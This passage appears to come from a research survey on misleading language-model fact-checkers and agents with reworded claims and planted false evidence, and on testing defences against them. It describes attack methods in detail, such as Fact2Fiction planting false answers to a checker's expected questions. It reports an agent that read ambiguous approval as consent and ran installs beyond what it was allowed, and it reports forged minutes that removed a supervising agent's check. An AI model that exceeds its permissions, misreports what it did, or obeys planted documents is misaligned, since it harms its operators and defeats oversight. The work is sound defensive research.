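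*DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested rewording attacks on complete systems that search the live web. Its attacker replaced names with indirect descriptions, used rare synonyms and double negatives, and added true but irrelevant facts. It revised each claim against a stand-in checker, then tried the result on three others. The attack most affected DEFAME, an agentic checker, whose accuracy on 1,642 claims fell from 78.7% to 53.7%. The attack success rate, which counts only wrong verdicts on claims that passed checks that their meaning was preserved, was 31.4% for DEFAME and about 19% for the other two systems.

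When the attacker checked the meaning of its revised claims, the rate of valid successes rose from 23.1% to 36.6%. The stand-in changed its verdict on a similar share of claims with the check (42.1%) and without it (43.3%).

The stand-in often found published fact-checks of the original claims. Rewording a claim may work partly by making these fact-checks harder to find. If so, it would do less damage to checks of new claims, which have no published fact-checks yet.

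### False answers to the checker's own questions

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fact2Fiction*, attacked DEFAME and another agentic checker, InFact, by adding evidence without changing the claim. They used real claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged, each with its own collection of web pages (about 823 on average).

The adversary submits the claim and reads the checker's justification. A planning agent guesses up to ten questions the checker will ask and plans a false answer to each to contradict the justification. It assigns more documents to the questions that seem to have mattered most. A second agent writes the documents, each limited to 30 words, and puts a likely search query in front of each.

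For example, a checker rejected the claim that a New Zealand food bill bans gardening, on the grounds that the bill did not restrict growing food for personal use. The planned answer replaced the ban with made-up strict registration rules for sharing and trading food, which would severely limit gardening.

The researchers enlarged the document collection by 1% to 8%, adding roughly 8 to 66 documents per claim. The table compares the attack with four simpler ones. An attack succeeds if it reverses a verdict that the checker had got right, from "supported" to "refuted" or the other way round. DEFAME had correctly labelled 269 claims as supported or refuted, and InFact 274.

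| Planted text | DEFAME, about 8 documents | InFact, about 8 | DEFAME, about 66 | InFact, about 66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The false claim, or a denial of the true one | 17.8% | 14.6% | 18.2% | 16.4% |
| An instruction to give the wrong verdict | 19.3% | 16.1% | 21.2% | 13.9% |
| False evidence | 24.5% | 31.8% | 42.4% | 43.4% |
| False evidence with the claim in front (*PoisonedRAG*) | 33.5% | 35.8% | 42.4% | 45.3% |
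| *Fact2Fiction* | 42.4% | 46.0% | 63.6% | 59.9% |

With about eight planted documents, false evidence reversed more than twice as many of InFact's verdicts as bare assertions did. The gap is hard to attribute to retrieval, because false evidence made up 20.5% of what the search retrieved and assertions made up 19.7%. The evidence was probably longer and more varied than the assertions, so its content may not explain the whole gap. Instructions did no better than assertions.

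Splitting claims into questions gave some protection against generic false evidence. With about 66 documents, *PoisonedRAG* reversed 57.4% of verdicts by a simple checker that searched for the claim itself, 42.4% of DEFAME's and 45.3% of InFact's. *Fact2Fiction* removed most of that advantage and reversed 65.7% of the simple checker's verdicts.

He et al. warn that a fact-checker's justification helps its attackers. Their results suggest that it helps more with choosing where to plant documents than with choosing what to write. When they spread about eight documents evenly over InFact's likely questions, the attack's success rate fell from 46.0% to 33.6%. When they planned the false answers without the justification, the rate fell only to 43.4%. Attacks on DEFAME showed the same pattern.

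The researchers added their documents directly to the collections, which in this benchmark came from Google searches. A real adversary would have to get several pages per claim into those search results. He et al. consider this realistic because the sources include sites where anyone can post, while Ou et al. think control over evidence on the open web is often unrealistic. Neither team tested whether it is feasible by publishing pages.

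### A debate that produces one passage

*Debate to Deceive* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) produces false evidence by having two agents argue about a claim. One agent defends the correct verdict and the other the wrong one. They go through basic facts, standard arguments, new arguments with rebuttals, and a closing summary. At each step, both choose an appeal to logic, emotion or credibility, and they gradually favour the appeals that work better against the opponent. The closing summary for the wrong side becomes the planted passage. If the target model rejects it, the agent rewrites it using the target's verdict.

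The attack succeeded if the target gave the wrong verdict the attacker wanted. On claims about general knowledge, health, climate and science, the success rate was 100% for three small models and 88% for a fourth. *ADMIT* (2025), an earlier method in which a single agent repeatedly revises a passage, reached 81% to 85% on the same models. AutoDAN, a jailbreaking method adapted to fact-checking, reached 100% on all four, so the debate had no advantage over the best baseline against undefended targets.

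The debate method succeeded in 98.8% of 800 undefended trials against the larger Qwen3-32B. For this test, Huang and colleagues also checked that each passage argued for the wrong verdict. Otherwise, a passage that defended the truth could have counted as a success if the target happened to answer wrongly.

These rates are so high partly because the researchers put one passage directly into the target's space for evidence, with no search and no true evidence beside it. Huang and colleagues argue that a deployed checker could also receive planted evidence without a rebuttal. This could happen with an obscure product like the K-20, but it is the best case for the adversary.

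The researchers estimate that Qwen would have given the wrong verdict in 23.5% of trials after reading only the claim, without any persuasion. Excluding these trials left the attack's success rate at 99.0%, so they do not explain the result. They do suggest that the model often lacked the knowledge to resist persuasion.

The choice of appeal made little difference. Agents that picked one at random succeeded in 95.6% of trials, compared with 97.9% for agents that adapted their choice. Both rates are so close to 100% that the test could hardly have detected an advantage for citing credible sources. The debate itself may matter more. In a separate test on 210 claims, the debate succeeded on 80.0% and a single agent on 18.1%. The single agent's rate is surprisingly low, given that *ADMIT* also uses one agent, so the single-agent version may have been a weak baseline.

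*The Facade of Truth* (2026) gives stronger evidence that revision helps the attacker, and on a more capable model. On the hardest of its three levels, GPT-5 correctly judged 95.3% of claims to be misinformation when it saw no fabricated evidence. A baseline form of fabricated evidence raised this to 99.0%, apparently because the crude forgeries made the model more suspicious. The paper's own method lowered it to 38.8% after one round and 24.6% after five.

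### Rewording or added evidence?

| | Rewording the claim | Adding false evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What the adversary must control | The text that the checker receives | Documents that the checker will retrieve |
| What goes wrong | The search misses true evidence, or the checker fails to connect it to the claim | The search returns false evidence and the checker believes it |
| What remains afterwards | A vague or convoluted claim, but no false source | False documents that others can find, trace and refute |

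Rewording a claim takes less effort than planting evidence, but it works only if the adversary's wording reaches the checker. If the factory's engineer asks whether the K-20 is rated for 200 °C, the seller cannot make that question vaguer, but a planted test report can still influence the answer.

Planted documents and obfuscation can damage the same stage of fact-checking. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, describes planted "jamming" documents that make correct evidence harder to find or use. Obfuscation also keeps the fact-checker from reaching true evidence, but without changing the document collection.

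When rewording causes a mistake, an investigator may find only honest sources and a bad inference. After a planting attack, the investigator can examine the false report if the system recorded what it retrieved and the adversary has not taken the page down. But while the page stays up, it can mislead the next system that searches for the valve.

The published success rates do not show which route is more effective, because the 38% for obfuscation comes from a small model that had the correct evidence and the 98.8% for debate comes from a larger one that had none. Liu and colleagues note that the field still lacks a common benchmark.

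Even for DEFAME, which researchers attacked both by rewording claims and by planting text for it to retrieve, the results are not comparable. Ou et al. used live web searches and counted wrong verdicts on reworded claims that kept their meaning. He et al. used different claims and fixed document collections, and counted only correct verdicts that were completely reversed. The 31.4% for rewording lies between the 17.8% for planting bare assertions and the 42.4% for *Fact2Fiction* with about eight documents, so the choice of planted text alone could change which attack looks stronger.

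## Cases from deployed systems

False evidence has reached deployed AI systems through a chat channel, a reporter's website, a preprint server and a network of propaganda sites. The systems may have acted as they did because of this evidence, but persistent pressure or a lack of better pages to retrieve may also explain their behavior.

### A vending machine and a forged board meeting

In mid-November 2025, Anthropic let an AI agent called Claudius run a vending machine in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal. Claudius had instructions to make a profit, and it ordered stock, set prices and talked to customers over Slack. The Journal's Joanna Stern described the trial in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima also carried.

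The first version ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the journalists defeated it apparently without using any documents. Over several hours and more than 140 messages, the reporter Katherine Long persuaded it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a free-for-all. Her colleague Rob Barry claimed, without evidence, that it had broken a company rule, and demanded that it stop charging. The rule was fake, but the agent cut every price to zero.

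The second version ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had a supervisor, an AI agent named Seymour Cash. For a while, Claudius turned down requests for price cuts and special orders. Then Long showed it a PDF that described the business as a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the Journal's staff. She also supplied minutes of an invented board meeting, with people from the Slack channel as board members. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and halted all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, which accepted it after the two discussed it, and everything became free again.

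This is a clear case of fabricated evidence changing what an agent did. The minutes recorded a decision, and the agents concluded they had to comply. The documents probably helped, since plain requests had just failed. But Long had also prepared a better story this time, and Stern does not report anyone making the same claims to this version without documents. Anthropic and Andon Labs, the startup that set up the machine, suggested another cause, that Claudius may have lost track of its goals as instructions and conversations filled its context window, the limited text a model can take in at once.

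One incident suggests that Claudius could sometimes be persuaded without documents. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a vote in the company's offices on a name for the new supervisor. One employee said that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir, and Claudius believed this without evidence. After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir himself was now the chief executive. Anthropic had added no new defences against manipulation, and it suspects that many of the agents' problems came from their training to be helpful.

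Seymour, the supervisor, was a weak check on Claudius, partly because it ran on the same model and, according to Anthropic, shared many of its blind spots. In Anthropic's trial, Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. At the Journal, Claudius misled another agent with the minutes, but probably not on purpose, since it seems to have believed them itself.

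### A hot dog champion and a disease nobody had

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, used a single page on his personal website to get ChatGPT and Google's AI answers to repeat false claims within 24 hours. As he explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the page said that competitive hot dog eating was popular among technology journalists and ranked him first, based on an invented contest in South Dakota.

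The invented contest was weak evidence, and the lack of other pages explains the result better. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data on searches for the topic is a flat line. Germain also invented a list of traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. When the Scientific American interviewer searched for it during their conversation, Google's AI summary described a Portland sergeant who directed traffic with hoops.

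Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take Germain's title with a page about a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot she asked still named Germain as champion. He thinks this was mainly because other pages now mentioned his ranking, including his own BBC article, which repeated the claim while explaining that it was false. If he is right, her page had to compete with those pages, while his original page had no competition. But a single failure could also be due to chance.

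Companies have a stronger motive than Germain did. He cited a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind and, in about 44% of cases, relied on a list in which a company ranked itself first. He also found AI answers about a medical product that drew on a fake study published by a company. This case resembles the forged valve report more than the hot dog ranking does, because the company supported a claim with invented research. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* dates public reports of self-promoting lists in Google's AI answers to May 2025. Google now explicitly bans attempts to manipulate the AI responses in its search engine.

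Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called "bixonimania", supposedly linked to blue light from screens, and the research behind it. In early 2024, her team published two blog posts about the condition and two preprints, which are papers that have not been peer reviewed. By April, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot was calling it an intriguing and relatively rare condition. Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it.

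Some of these answers came from questions that named the disease. Since the team had made up the word, a search for it could find little except their own material. Questions about symptoms were a harder test, because many real pages discuss sore eyes. Osmanovic Thunström says in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that when she described only symptoms, chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled out the others and mentioned screens and blue light.

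She gave the papers a fictitious university and a named researcher to make them look credible. But she published the blog posts too, so the case does not show whether the academic format made any difference. The papers also contained obvious warnings. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and one methods section states that the entire paper is made up. The search software may have passed the chatbots only an extract without these lines, or the chatbots may have received them and not acted on them. A check that only confirmed that the papers existed would not have detected that they were fake.

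Human researchers missed the warnings as well. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) cited the invented disease in a peer-reviewed journal article, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*. The journal's notice, *Retraction* (2026), attributes the paper's withdrawal to three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra disagreed with the decision.

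Osmanovic Thunström believes that this citation made language models more likely to treat the disease as real. It cannot explain the answers from April 2024, because the citing paper appeared that November. She designed the project to show how false material gets into training data, but the first answers more likely came from live search, because training and releasing a model usually takes longer than the few months between her posts and those answers.

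### Who is the Pravda network writing for?

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers.

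Some researchers believe the network is deliberately feeding AI systems. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, named this practice "LLM grooming". Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports the group's warning that the network appeared to target chatbots rather than human readers. The group's own article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, more cautiously calls this a "potential intent".

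*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council, goes further and calls the intention to influence AI almost certain. DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers use for training. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site also provides a map of its pages that makes them easy for automated programs to copy, but this is weak evidence of a plan to influence AI because ordinary websites do the same to attract readers through search engines.

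An article in the archive may also never reach a model, because developers filter their training data. DFRLab could not test for Pravda articles because the training data of the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B Base, ended in December 2023. When DFRLab gave this model the opening of an older article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. But it reproduced nothing from another Russian propaganda site, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Reproducing an article from its opening also does not show that a model would state the article's claims as fact when a user asks a question.

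In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) argue that a simpler explanation is the *data void*, a topic with so few reliable pages that a search returns whatever else exists. They put 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, running each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four of those 34 used the site to support a false claim, though about a third of the others presented it as one side of conflicting reports.

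Almost all the citations came from questions about obscure details that mainstream news had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues would expect successful grooming to affect a wider range of questions. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing its full set, and counting some answers even though they flagged the claim as disinformation. The 33% and 5% figures therefore do not measure the same thing.

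Their study is good evidence of how Pravda pages got into chatbot answers in April 2025, but weaker evidence of what the network's owners want. They argue that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on niche subjects, whereas Pravda copies everything. But a publisher that can translate millions of articles cheaply doesn't need to find the gaps first, because some of its pages will fill them anyway. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, attributes some chatbot errors to data voids and others to deliberate corruption.

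The study also provides little evidence about training, because the chatbots it tested had probably finished most of their training before the archive acquired the bulk of its Pravda articles. Only three of the 13 questions concerned widely debunked claims, so the comparison between broad and obscure subjects depends on very few topics. For the answers examined so far, the lack of better pages is the stronger explanation. Neither study shows whether the network's growing presence in the archive has affected newer models.

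### An agent that nobody attacked

Material can influence an agent even if nobody wrote it for that purpose. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an incident at a University of Cincinnati laboratory that used six AI agents. The main agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and could execute any command on the computer. When the head of the laboratory asked about a new software tool, this agent recommended installing it immediately. A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, objected that nobody had examined the tool's security. The head agreed to wait, and the second agent told the first to stand down.

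Six hours later, the head forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion. The thread, written for human developers, mentioned Google's involvement, described an excited community of users and included installation commands to copy. The agent presented the tool as the solution to a problem it had noticed. The head replied "continué", meaning that the agent should keep talking, but the agent took this as approval and started installing the tool.

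The agent installed 107 add-ons and overwrote the list of the 17 it already had. When a step failed, it tried another that reached further into the system, ending with an administrator command that the computer blocked. The head stopped it after about twelve minutes. The second agent found and removed one unauthorised package the next day, but only a later investigation revealed the full damage.

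Nobody in this case fabricated anything or wanted the agent to install the tool. The thread may not have caused the installation, because the agent already favoured the tool before reading the thread. The agent also had conflicting instructions, to ask when uncertain and to be resourceful before asking, and no technical barrier enforced the earlier refusal. Cuadros and Maiga acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes from a single incident. Cuadros also built the system and took part in the incident, so their account relies mainly on the system's logs.

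The logs confirm what the agent did, but its own explanations don't reliably show why, and they are a poor substitute for an experiment. It first reported the blocked command as a technical problem with a missing component. In a structured interview afterwards, it called the incident a policy violation and said the tool's benefits had seemed to cancel the order to stand down.

### What case reports leave out

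These cases can't be used to calculate a success rate without knowing how many attempts were made. Nearly 70 journalists had access to Claudius, but Stern doesn't report how many tricks they tried or how many Claudius rejected. Failures rarely make the news, and Notopoulos's probably did only because she was trying to beat a famous success. Even a complete record from the Journal would be a poor guide to how often ordinary customers would succeed, because the journalists were trying hard to break one machine.

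In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) measured how often web-searching systems use or cite false pages on neglected subjects, or "data voids". They published one page for each of 56 data voids, and the page's content or a link to it appeared in 31% of responses from three systems. Only 26.8% of the planted content that the systems used or cited came with a warning. A system can use or cite a page without being persuaded by it, so 31% is not a rate of successful persuasion.

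Testing whether the forged minutes changed the outcome at the Journal would require restoring Claudius to its state just before Long's message and running it many times. Some copies would receive the PDF and minutes, some the same claims typed as an ordinary message, and some only a request for free snacks. Another set would receive the documents with an empty conversation history, to test the theory about the full context window. The equivalent test for the laboratory in Cincinnati would give the agent the same question and the same "continué" without the forwarded thread.

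Repeating a public case later does not provide that comparison, because publicity changes what the systems find. Bixonimania now has its own Wikipedia page, and a search for Germain's ranking can return articles about the hoax. Answers can also vary without any obvious change in the evidence. Futurism reports that ChatGPT described bixonimania to the journal Nature as probably made up, then a few days later described it as real.

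## Tests of defences

An agent that never changed its answer would have ignored the forged board minutes at The Wall Street Journal, but it would also ignore the manufacturer's datasheet if it had the K-20's temperature limit wrong. A test of a defence therefore needs to measure both how often the model abandons a right answer after a misleading argument and how often it corrects a wrong answer after a valid one. Many published tests report only the first rate.

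### Why one rate is not enough

Subtracting one rate from the other gives a rough measure of how well a model tells good arguments from bad ones:

discrimination = share of wrong answers corrected − share of right answers abandoned

A model that accepts every argument scores 0 (100 − 100), as does a model that rejects every argument (0 − 0). A test that counts only how often a model abandons a right answer would give a perfect score to the model that rejects every argument.

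Evidence can make a model more likely both to abandon right answers and to correct wrong ones. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, every message stated an answer, and most also included some kind of appeal. When a message only stated an answer, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abandoned 32.2% of their right answers on average and corrected 78.1% of their wrong ones. Adding data or statistics raised these figures to 40.9% and 85.8%. Emotional appeals raised the share of right answers abandoned by only 2 to 2.5 percentage points.

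Adding evidence thus increased the effect of misleading messages by 8.7 points and of valid ones by 7.7. A defence that made these models discount all evidence might therefore lose about as much on valid messages as it gained on misleading ones. The messages with evidence were also longer than the bare statements, so some of the effect may come from length. In seven smaller models, the bare statement alone changed 76% of right answers, and adding evidence did not make the models easier to mislead.

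### Telling the model to be careful

The simplest defence is a warning in the model's instructions. Amayuelas and colleagues warned the honest agents in their debates that an adversary might try to persuade them. The warning generally raised the group's accuracy on questions about common misconceptions and lowered its agreement with the adversary, but it did not help every model. The leader agent in the water-pipe experiment often accepted the wrong answer despite a similar warning.

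*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* tested a more balanced instruction, which told Llama 3.1 8B to weigh evidence carefully, accept correct information and resist the rest. The instruction had little effect on exam questions, where the model abandoned 94.8% of its right answers, compared with 96.7% without it, and still corrected nearly all its wrong ones. On questions about safe behaviour, the instruction lowered the share of right answers abandoned from 94.2% to 81.1% and raised the share of wrong answers corrected from 71.7% to 87.3%.

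A blunter instruction had a much larger effect in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs*. Telling models to keep their correct answers despite persuasive arguments raised GPT-4o mini's robustness score from 60.1 to 95.0. But a model cannot identify which of its answers are correct, so it can follow the instruction by keeping all of them, and the robustness score would not show this.

The same paper tested asking models to state their confidence along with each answer, because people who repeatedly express an attitude tend to hold on to it. Asking for confidence made models easier to mislead in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject.

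Yang and colleagues found that a warning placed before the user's question did not stop Ghostwriter, their attack that wraps invented evidence in instructions. A stronger warning in the system prompt helped slightly. It told the model to rely on what it had learned in training, but that cannot help a purchasing agent with a question about a valve that was not in the training data.

Zhang and colleagues gave a more specific instruction to a search agent running on GPT-5 mini. The agent had to keep the original question and its conditions fixed, and to state exactly what each piece of evidence supported before using it. The attack used true answers to neighbouring questions. The test covered 100 questions, with three runs each.

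| Instruction | Accuracy without the attack | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost | Neighbouring answer adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.0% | 52.0% | 12.0 points | 20.7% |
| State what each source supports | 64.3% | 53.7% | 10.7 points | 14.3% |

With the instruction, the agent adopted the neighbouring answer 6.4 percentage points less often, but its accuracy under attack rose by only 1.7 points. In 300 runs, that is about 19 fewer adoptions and 5 more correct answers. In most of the runs where the instruction prevented adoption, the agent seems to have made some other mistake. The 95% confidence interval for the drop in adoption is 0.7 to 12.0 points, so the true benefit could be very small.

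Accuracy without the attack hardly changed, so the instruction did not make the agent reject good evidence in general. It may still have stopped the agent from using a neighbouring fact as a clue, as Gemini 3 Flash did on another benchmark.

### Warning a judge about citations

Developers often use a language model as a judge to choose between two answers. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested whether such judges can learn to ignore invented citations without further training. They took 500 pairs of answers to questions about common misconceptions and had another model add fabricated studies, institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong answer in each pair, leaving the right answer plain.

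The researchers tried two remedies. In one, they warned the judge about this bias before it chose. In the other, called *self-debiasing*, the judge chose, examined its decision for signs of the bias, and chose again. A separate set of 500 pairs used assertive wording for the wrong answer and hesitant wording for the right one, with no invented sources. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer.

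| Judge | Assertive wrong answer | Wrong answer with invented citations | Citations, after a warning | Citations, after self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Invented citations misled the models far more than confident wording did, even though the confident set also made the right answer sound unsure. Gemma did no better than chance against the invented citations. This is fairly good evidence that fabricated sources can mislead a model when confident wording mostly does not. However, the citations also added jargon and extra detail, so the fabricated sources may not explain the whole effect.

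The warning worked better than self-debiasing for all three judges. Claude made 106 mistakes on the citation pairs, of which the warning fixed 62 and self-debiasing 28. When self-debiasing failed, Claude had typically identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still judged its decision unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. For six other kinds of bias, including a preference for longer answers, self-debiasing usually worked better.

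It is unknown how much the defence harms the judging of properly cited answers. Every citation in the test belonged to a wrong answer, so a judge that always chose the answer without citations would have scored 100%. In the AuthorityBench experiments, real citations already made most models do worse on true claims, which is some reason to worry. A fairer test would add genuine citations to half of the right answers.

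### Filtering the answers

A filter is a separate program that inspects text and blocks or flags it. Yang and colleagues first tried two ready-made filters on the answers that Ghostwriter had influenced. When these filters flagged an answer, they were right more than 92% of the time, but they missed at least 45% of the affected answers.

The researchers then wrote a policy describing this kind of manipulation and gave it to gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that classifies text according to written rules.

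| Test set | Attacked answers flagged | Ordinary answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes and falsehoods | 80.5% | 1.4% |
| Questions about social bias | 76.8% | 2.1% |
| Hostile statements about minorities | 72.3% | 3.5% |

Attacks are presumably rare, so even with a false-positive rate of 1.4%, most of the answers the filter flags would be false alarms. If one answer in 1,000 came from an attack, then in a million answers the filter would catch 805 of the 1,000 attacked ones and flag about 14,000 ordinary ones, or 17 for each attack it caught. Each check costs about a tenth of a cent and takes half a second, so dealing with false alarms is a bigger problem than the price of running the filter.

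The filter checks the model's answer rather than the planted document, which is useful when nobody can inspect the model's input. However, its false-positive rate is then for ordinary answers to the same questions, and does not show how often the filter would flag a truthful answer full of statistics and references, which looks more like Ghostwriter's output.

Models can be much better at spotting a manipulated answer than at avoiding one. GPT-5.4 supported the false claim in most of Yang's attacks on it. But when it judged GPT-4o's answers, it labelled 93% of those given under attack and 11% of the ordinary ones as unsafe. Most of the claims in this test were offensive or plainly harmful. A claim such as "The K-20 is rated for 200 °C" is neither, so a filter that looks for harmful content would likely miss it.

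### Training resistance and openness together

Extra training changes the model itself. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) showed early on why such training needs both good and bad arguments.

They had two small models discuss trivia questions, generated several possible replies at each turn, and continued the conversation from each one. A reply earned a point if it gave the right answer, plus all the points earned by the replies that followed it. Refusing to change an answer therefore scored well if the answer was right and badly if it was wrong. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies. One version learned only from examples of resisting persuasion, one only from examples of accepting it, and one from an equal mix of both, a method they called *persuasion-balanced training*.

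The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B in new conversations. The other speaker argued for a wrong answer against a right one in half of them, and the reverse in the other half.

| Training | Accuracy when offered a wrong answer | Accuracy when offered a right answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
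| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

A separate test measured only how often the model adopted misinformation. Training to resist lowered that rate from 60.8% to 15.1%, while balanced training lowered it to 22.7%. The version trained to resist scored best of the four on this test, even though it had become nearly impossible to correct. Some training runs produced a model that avoided wrong answers by refusing to answer questions at all.

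Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined how a smaller model decided whether to switch answers after balanced training. The probabilities the model assigned to its own answer and to the alternative predicted its choice about 96% of the time. How confident each speaker sounded made no significant difference. The model had learned to compare claims with its parametric knowledge, which works well for trivia but offers little protection on the K-20, where it has no knowledge to compare them with.

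*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* used a similar method in 2025 on Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o mini wrote replies that rejected misleading messages and accepted valid ones, and the researchers trained Llama to prefer these replies to its own.

| Questions | Training | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam knowledge | None | 96.7% | 98.7% | +2 |
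| Exam knowledge | Resisting only | 6.6% | 14.4% | +8 |
| Exam knowledge | Balanced | 73.5% | 89.4% | +16 |
| Safe behaviour | None | 94.2% | 71.7% | −23 |
| Safe behaviour | Resisting only | 0.7% | 1.2% | +1 |
| Safe behaviour | Balanced | 14.0% | 70.3% | +56 |

The paper's main result is a large improvement on questions about safe behaviour. On exam questions, the balanced model still gave up nearly three-quarters of its right answers. The model may have learned to recognise the safe answer, which would let it resist a bad argument without judging it but would not help with questions about chemistry or contract law. The attacks also mixed evidence with emotion and bare repetition, so these averages do not show how well the training works against evidence in particular.

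*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs* tested a narrower kind of training in 2026. The researchers collected conversations in which each model had abandoned a correct answer, and used 400 of them to train that model to identify the persuader's tactics and keep its answer. The table gives robustness scores, with higher scores for models that are harder to mislead.

| Model | No defence | Instruction to keep correct answers | Extra training |
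|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 |

Training almost eliminated the problem in GPT-4o mini but had almost no effect on either Llama model, even though each had trained on its own failures. GPT-4o mini was trained through OpenAI's service, while the others used a method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. This difference may explain part of GPT-4o mini's lead, but not the gap between Mistral and Llama, since both used the same method.

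For most of these models, the extra training improved little on a one-line instruction. The trained models also kept most of their knowledge, with initial accuracy between 92% and 99% in this test. But the robustness score measures only resistance to misleading arguments. GPT-4o mini could have scored 98.6 because it judges arguments very well or because it no longer changes its answers in response to any argument, and Stengel-Eskin's results make the second explanation hard to dismiss.

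### Three checks on a source

The defences so far change how a model reacts to an argument. Another approach is to check the evidence itself, in three steps:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it say what the arguer claims?
3. Does it answer the question?

The seller's invented laboratory report fails the first step if the purchasing agent checks with the laboratory. The datasheet for the K-20H passes the first two steps, because it is authentic and does give a limit of 230 °C, but fails the third because it describes a different valve. Zhang and colleagues argue that filters for reliability and truth will miss such documents, since nothing is wrong with them in isolation. Their instruction to state what each source supports partly tests the third step. Its modest effect suggests that a model asked to perform this check may not do it well.

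A planted report can pass all three checks. If the seller publishes it on a website that imitates a laboratory's, the page exists, contains the claim that the K-20 survived 210 °C, and concerns the right valve. For the first check, the agent should therefore do more than confirm that the page exists. It should get the laboratory's contact details from another source and ask the laboratory whether the test took place.

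One-sided evidence is even harder to detect. The third step would catch the seller's certificate, letter and catalogue page, because none of them states the K-20's rated limit. But if the seller ran 20 real leak tests at 200 °C and sent only the report of the one the valve passed, that report would get through all three steps.

Checking can also lead an agent to reject valid corrections if it treats claims it could not verify as false. An engineer who has noticed a soft seal may have no document to cite, and some true reports are behind a paywall or exist only on paper. The agent would do better to give such claims less weight and look for another source.

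### Debate with verified quotations

Software can do part of the second step, checking quotations against their source, without any judgement. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models debated questions about a story that the judge could not read, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. Both could quote the story, and a program marked whether each quotation matched the text, so the judge could see when a debater had invented a passage.

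In debates about stories, model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges find the truth. Amayuelas and colleagues borrowed one of the techniques used to make debaters more persuasive, choosing the best of several arguments, but it lowered the accuracy of their groups, probably because they gave it only to the adversary. In the debates about stories, the honest side improved too, and it had a text that the judge could trust.

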